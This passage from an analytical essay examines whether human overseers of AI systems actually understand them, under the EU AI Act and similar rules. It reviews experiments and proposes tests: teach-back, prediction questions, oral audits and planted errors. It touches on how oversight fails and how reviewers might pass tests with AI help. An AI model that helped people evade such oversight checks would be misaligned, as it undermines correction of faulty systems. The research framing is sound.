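The experiment also didn't test whether people understood the explanations. Some may have understood that the model favoured men and not minded, since 51% of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. Others may have cared more about their pay. The generic model was more accurate (about 91% compared with 85%), so following it may have been profitable. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

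The experiment therefore shows that an explanation, a warning and the power to override may not achieve what Article 14 aims for, but it doesn't show that the overseers lacked understanding. This may be a more serious problem for supporters of comprehension requirements, because it suggests that people can see a flaw and still have no good reason to correct it, which a test of understanding wouldn't solve.

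An article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations even after an explanation of how it worked. But the article also mentions successes, such as child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Oversight can therefore work, but predicting when it will is harder.

### Programmers whose code worked

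*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, did test understanding. It asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two short coding tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Some had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill that someone reviewing AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The size of the quiz gap is uncertain because the study had so few people, and a rough calculation gives a range of about 4 to 30 percentage points.

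The AI group did worse even though the participants knew that a quiz was coming. However, the researchers had also encouraged them to work quickly, as many employers do.

Programmers who left most of the work to the assistant averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain its code, or who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. This fits the view that AI-supplied explanations can help people who make an effort to use them. But each of these groups had only a few members, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. The more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway.

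For a rule like LLVM's, this means working code is poor evidence that its author understands it. Writing the code by hand isn't proof either, since the group without AI still got a third of the quiz wrong. The study covered a single short session with an unfamiliar tool, so the gap might be smaller for experienced contributors working on code they know well. It might be larger for people who let an AI agent do the whole job and never see most of the code.

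### From the experiments to the law

Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so nobody has shown that organisations comply with it in name only, but the wording of the rules shows that they could. CK's case suggests that something similar has already happened under the GDPR, since the Vienna authorities accepted an explanation that a court had found inadequate. The two main experiments show that people can be given an explanation and a warning and still fail to prevent discrimination, and that they can produce working code they only half understand.

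The prediction that banks and welfare offices will treat the AI Act as paperwork assumes that they will choose the easiest proof that regulators accept. This seems likely where inspections are rare, because teaching people to understand a system takes far more staff time than issuing certificates. It seems less likely where a regulator questions overseers in person or a court might award damages.

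We also can't infer from the experiments how real overseers will behave. Participants faced no penalty for poor oversight, and someone who could lose their job over a bad decision might check more carefully. On the other hand, participants made only 12 choices each, and someone who has approved 10,000 correct recommendations in a row might hardly check at all.

### Why a weakly met duty may still be useful

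Supporters can reply that these duties do some good even if overseers understand little, partly by improving design. A provider that has to comply with Article 14 can't sell a credit-scoring system that gives the bank no way to override a score. Even if only one loan officer in twenty understands the system well enough to spot a bad score, that officer can override it.

The duties also make it clearer who is responsible. Deployers must assign oversight to people with enough authority and keep the system's logs for at least six months. After a wrongful refusal, an investigator can ask who was in charge, what training they had and how many cases they handled that day. LLVM's contributors are likewise responsible for what they submit, even when they used an AI tool.

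Green objects that the blame may then fall on an overseer who never had a real chance of preventing the error. Article 26(2) partly addresses this, because a deployer that assigns oversight to someone untrained or powerless has itself broken the rule. But if a certificate is enough to prove training, the overseer may still take the blame.

A vague duty can also become more demanding over time. "Meaningful information" was vague enough for the Vienna authorities to accept very little, but it gave CK grounds to sue and the Court of Justice of the EU something to interpret. The Court's ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). But the ruling came more than five years after CK had won in Austria, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, and few people would persist for so long.

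These benefits have to outweigh the risk that a weak duty reassures the public and makes bad systems easier to adopt. According to EDRi, under the new dates, systems on the market before 2 December 2027 may escape the high-risk rules unless their providers substantially modify them. Researchers might be able to study part of this by comparing similar systems released shortly before and after that date. If the later ones had clearer warnings and easier overrides, that would suggest the duty had improved design, even if their users understood no more than before. The comparison would need care, because the providers with the worst systems have the most to gain from releasing them early.

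## Tests that separate real from nominal comprehension

A training certificate shows that a loan officer attended a course. Testing whether the officer understands the bank's credit-scoring system requires a task that people who don't understand it would usually get wrong. The officer could explain the system unaided, predict what it will do when a fact changes, apply what they know to an unfamiliar case, or look for planted errors. All four tasks reveal more than the certificate does, but people can pass or fail each of them for reasons unrelated to their understanding.

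### Explaining the matter unaided

Doctors must make sure that patients understand an operation before consenting to it. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed studies of patient comprehension and found that it is limited. Asking patients whether they understand doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study from Romania, found that how well patients thought they understood didn't match their measured comprehension.

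In a "teach-back" check, the doctor asks the patient to explain the operation in their own words, including what could go wrong and what would happen without it, then corrects any mistakes and asks again. The review *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than other ways of informing patients. This is stronger evidence that teach-back helps people learn than that it measures understanding, because a patient who gets it right on the second attempt may only be repeating the correction.

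A comprehension check can also become a formality. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, but most did so by asking if participants had any questions. Only 35% said they used teach-back. The article also mentions an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, in which staff failed to confirm understanding in nearly 83%.

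Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a stricter version for AI companies in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and give the people responsible for it an oral examination at short notice. Those people could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. If nobody on the team could explain an important part of the work, the company would have to hold back any system that depended on that part until somebody could. No company has piloted the idea.

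The result of an oral examination depends heavily on the examiner. An examiner who knows little about credit scoring may pass a confident speaker who has memorised the manual and fail a nervous one who knows the system well. Follow-up questions help expose memorised answers, and Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to make allowances for anxiety, disability and language.

### Predicting what a change would do

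In this test, the loan officer sees an application that the system refused and has to say whether the system would have approved it if the applicant's income were €300 a month higher. The tester checks the answer by running the altered application through the system. Marking questions about the system's own workings therefore takes little work and no expert. Questions about other subjects, such as what happens to a watch if its crystal vibrates twice as fast, still need a marker who knows the right answer.

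Experiments show that asking people to predict a system's answers can expose a false feeling of understanding, though nobody cited here has tried this as part of a comprehension requirement. When Hong and Roth asked people to predict GPT-4's answers, explanations greatly raised their confidence but hardly changed their accuracy. If people had only been asked how well they understood GPT-4, the explanations might have seemed to work. It remains unknown whether people who predict a system well also oversee it well, since an officer might correctly predict that a model will favour men and still do nothing about it.

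A longer test is harder to pass by guessing. On ten yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of seven, someone who guesses at random passes 17% of the time. With twenty questions and a pass mark of fourteen, this falls to 6%. People can also answer correctly from common sense, without understanding the explanation, since almost anyone would predict that a higher income helps. The tester should therefore include some changes with surprising effects, like the extra dependants that lowered one applicant's predicted risk in the study by Chromik and colleagues.

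### Applying the idea to a new case

Suppose the officer has learned that the system's scores are unreliable for people with a short credit history. The tester hands over the file of an applicant who moved to the country last year and asks how much to trust the score. The file doesn't mention the length of the credit history, so the officer has to recognise that the limitation applies to this applicant.

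A test of comprehension has to use cases that are new to the person taking it. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026) reports a thesis experiment in which people read passages about the natural and social sciences, then either reread them, read a study guide by ChatGPT, or filled in blanks in such a guide. Those who filled in blanks did better on test questions that matched the blanks, but no better on the test as a whole. If the test had contained only the matching questions, filling in blanks would have seemed to improve learning much more than it did.

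A bank that reuses the same twenty cases every year will have this problem once staff start discussing them. Writing new cases is expensive, and marking them takes judgement. An experienced lending officer may also handle the newcomer's file well without understanding anything about the software. This matters less if the bank mainly wants good decisions, but it makes the test poor evidence that the officer understands the software.

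### Finding planted errors

At US airports, software inserts images of bombs and bomb parts into the X-ray pictures of real carry-on bags. The Transportation Security Administration's page *Covert Testing* reports that the system has tens of thousands of these images and that screeners can encounter one at any time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) adds that screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

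Testers can also plant errors in AI output to check whether readers understand it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, planted errors in short financial briefs by using a figure from the wrong period, a figure from another company, or transposed digits. Finding these takes careful comparison more than understanding. The study also included an operating margin calculated from the wrong numerator, which is a better test because the reviewer has to know what an operating margin is.

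In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether human experts could spot errors planted in an AI system's scores. The researchers changed some of the system's scores for 12 teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then asked 12 people with teaching experience how far they agreed with each score. The experts knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Given one altered and one correct score, someone using these ratings could identify the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had to discard 8 of the 34 altered scores because they kept only errors that had a clear right answer and that a viewer could verify from the video. Including those eight would have unfairly penalized the experts for missing them.

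Planted errors test people during their ordinary work, under its usual time pressure. They also don't depend on people's confidence, which can be badly misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

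### Why people miss rare errors

A planted-error test can overstate how well people catch errors if it contains far more errors than real work does. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for invented statements and 3.45% for omissions in AI-written clinical summaries. People miss many targets this rare when they search for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

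People seem to miss rare targets more often mostly because they become readier to answer that nothing is there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much readier to answer "absent" (by 1.8 standard deviations), but didn't reliably change how well they could tell targets from other things. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that researchers published only their more striking results.

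Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The researchers couldn't control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as fatigue, might have caused both the mind wandering and the misses. If they are right, shorter shifts might help as much as better training.

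Planting targets can reduce misses as well as measure them. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people found 68.0% of rare letters normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra searches that always contained a target. False alarms didn't rise significantly. But in another experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, and planting only one of the letters didn't help them find the other. A bank that plants only transposed digits may therefore train its reviewers to find those, without learning whether they would notice a missing warning.

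Other studies are less encouraging about false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared one reader who also saw many planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read every scan. They used artificial images, and their participants weren't radiologists. In their more realistic experiment, planting targets raised both hits and false alarms but didn't convincingly improve discrimination, though the comparison was demanding because the alternative had a second reader. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study in which only one of seven remedies, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find rare targets. That remedy also raised false alarms.

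All of this research concerns images, and reading an argument is a different task. Still, it seems sensible for testers to plant many kinds of error and to avoid confirming after every sound analysis that it was sound. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every item made people even readier to answer "absent", probably because it kept reminding them how rare the targets were.

### A reviewer who catches 12 of 20

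Suppose a reviewer at an investment firm checks 200 AI-written analyses in a month. A tester has planted an error in 20 of them, and the reviewer catches 12. The estimated detection rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. Its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

The margin of error is roughly twice this, or about 22 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 38% to 82%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 39% to 78%.

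This figure means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound analyses that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The table shows three reviewers who each caught 12 planted errors, and gives d′, the measure of discrimination from the earlier experiments. We assume for now that the other 180 analyses were sound.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
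| Sound analyses rejected | 9 of 180 (5%) | 45 of 180 (25%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| d′ | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Reviewer C did no better than someone rejecting analyses at random. Asking reviewers to point to the error would reveal this, since someone rejecting at random would rarely identify the right one.

Some of the 180 analyses will contain errors that nobody planted. If three of the nine analyses that Reviewer A rejected turn out to contain such errors, those rejections were correct, and the false-alarm rate is about 3%. Someone therefore has to investigate the rejections before calculating the rate.

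Twenty errors are enough for some decisions. If the firm requires a detection rate of 80%, a reviewer who meets that standard would catch 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so Reviewer A very probably falls short. But a reviewer with a true rate of 50% would catch 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so we can't tell from this result whether the reviewer is mediocre or fairly good. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 96 planted errors, or nearly five months at this pace.

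### Making people think before they accept

Organisations can also change how people receive AI output. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "forcing steps" that interrupt automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. According to the summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the steps reduced overreliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

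Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. In another study, showing only part of an AI system's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better, perhaps because people need the whole solution to check it.

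Delay alone probably won't help much either. Becker and colleagues note that making people wait before responding did not eliminate the extra misses in searches for rare targets. Someone who has to wait thirty seconds before clicking "approve" can spend that time thinking about something else.

A chatbot's questions can even make people check its answers less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one week.

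| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the chatbot's questions were more satisfied and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They were hardly better at telling the two apart, with a d′ of about 0.7, compared with 0.6 for people who weren't asked questions. They accepted 60% of wrong answers when the error concerned something the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. They may have felt that the chatbot had already dealt with that part.

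These questions asked people what they wanted. Questions that make people reason about the answer may work better, and Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which such questions helped people recognise flawed claims. Daniela Fernandes, whose team found that ChatGPT users overestimated their scores, suggests in HIIT's account of the work that AI systems could ask users to explain their reasoning, but the team's experiments didn't test this. The closest evidence is the school experiment with 994 students, where the harm to later test scores was much smaller when the chatbot made students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers.

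Klopukh found that people who filled in blanks were less overconfident than those who reread the passages, and enjoyed the task more. As this result shows, people don't always dislike steps that help them, so their complaints aren't a reliable sign of success. The people who filled in blanks didn't score higher overall, however, so the exercise mostly improved their sense of what they knew.

### Cost, coaching and AI-written answers

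The most practical objection is that tests take time. If checking an analysis takes 15 minutes, the 20 planted errors take each reviewer five hours a month. Bodkin and colleagues would reduce the time by auditing a random sample of projects. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 90 minutes each, these take about 26 hours of meetings, plus preparation. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance, so sampling takes much longer to find ignorance when it is rare.

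People can also prepare for a test without learning what it is meant to measure. New questions and short notice make this harder. Some preparation is harmless, since an officer who studies the system for a week to pass an examination may end up understanding it. The main worry is people who memorise answers and then forget them, or who approved hundreds of decisions before they started studying.

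AI systems can now take some of these tests for people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. A reviewer might paste each analysis into such a system and beat Reviewer A without understanding any of the analyses. Litvak didn't measure false positives, though, so the best system might also have flagged much that was correct. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Planting omissions would make cheating harder for now, but the next models may catch them, so a rule shouldn't depend on this weakness.

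Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. If the firm only wants fewer errors, it should test the reviewer and the AI tool together and accept a high score. If it wants someone who can answer a client's questions or take over when the tool fails, the reviewer has to pass without it.

### What a rule would have to specify

A rule that made nominal compliance detectable at a bank might require a tester from outside the lending department to give each overseer twenty new prediction questions every six months, with a few days' notice and no AI help. During each six-month period, the tester would also plant at least 50 errors of several kinds among the overseer's ordinary cases. The bank would report detection and false-alarm rates to the regulator, with their margins of error. Any overseer who scored below a pass mark the regulator had set in advance would stop approving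 decisions until they passed a new test.

Each part prevents an easy way of complying without understanding. A tester from inside the department might mark colleagues leniently, and a bank that chose its own pass mark after seeing the results could set it low enough for everyone to pass. The regulator could also give the same test to staff who never took the bank's training course. If they did just as well, the course would be teaching nothing that the test measures.

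Ordinary logs can provide some evidence without any test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and an overseer has approved 1,000 of its decisions in a row, about 20 of them were probably wrong.

A rule also has to cover missing results, because otherwise the easiest way to hide a bad result is not to record it. The US government's audit office told the TSA to make sure that airports submitted complete results from their planted images, because some had not (GAO, 2016). Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, a team that misses the deadline for its examination faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until the examination takes place.

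### When nobody passes

If every overseer fails, the bank should first give the test to the system's builders. If they pass, the overseers need better training or better explanations. If the builders fail too, either the test is faulty or no one can understand the system.

Bodkin and colleagues openly exempt some matters instead of lowering the pass mark until somebody reaches it, which would bring back nominal compliance. Engineers would have to explain the design of their work and how they carried it out, but they would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. Some exemption is necessary because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces its answers. But the industry's understanding may decline as AI does more of the work, and the standard would then decline with it. A fixed list of exemptions that a regulator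 reviews in public would be harder to weaken.

The right substitute for understanding depends on whether anyone can measure the results. When software screens emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, doctors later find out whether the patient had one, so a regulator could reasonably accept a good record on recent cases and stop asking operators to understand each alert. With bail decisions, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Vredenburgh would forbid some high-stakes systems when even experts can't help the people affected, and this position is more persuasive in cases like bail.

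Either way, the records should show that nobody passed the test. A bank misleads a loan applicant if it writes "reviewed and understood" on a refusal based on a score that no one there can explain. If it instead writes that no one can explain the score, but 40% of last year's borrowers with the same score failed to repay, the applicant at least has a claim to dispute.
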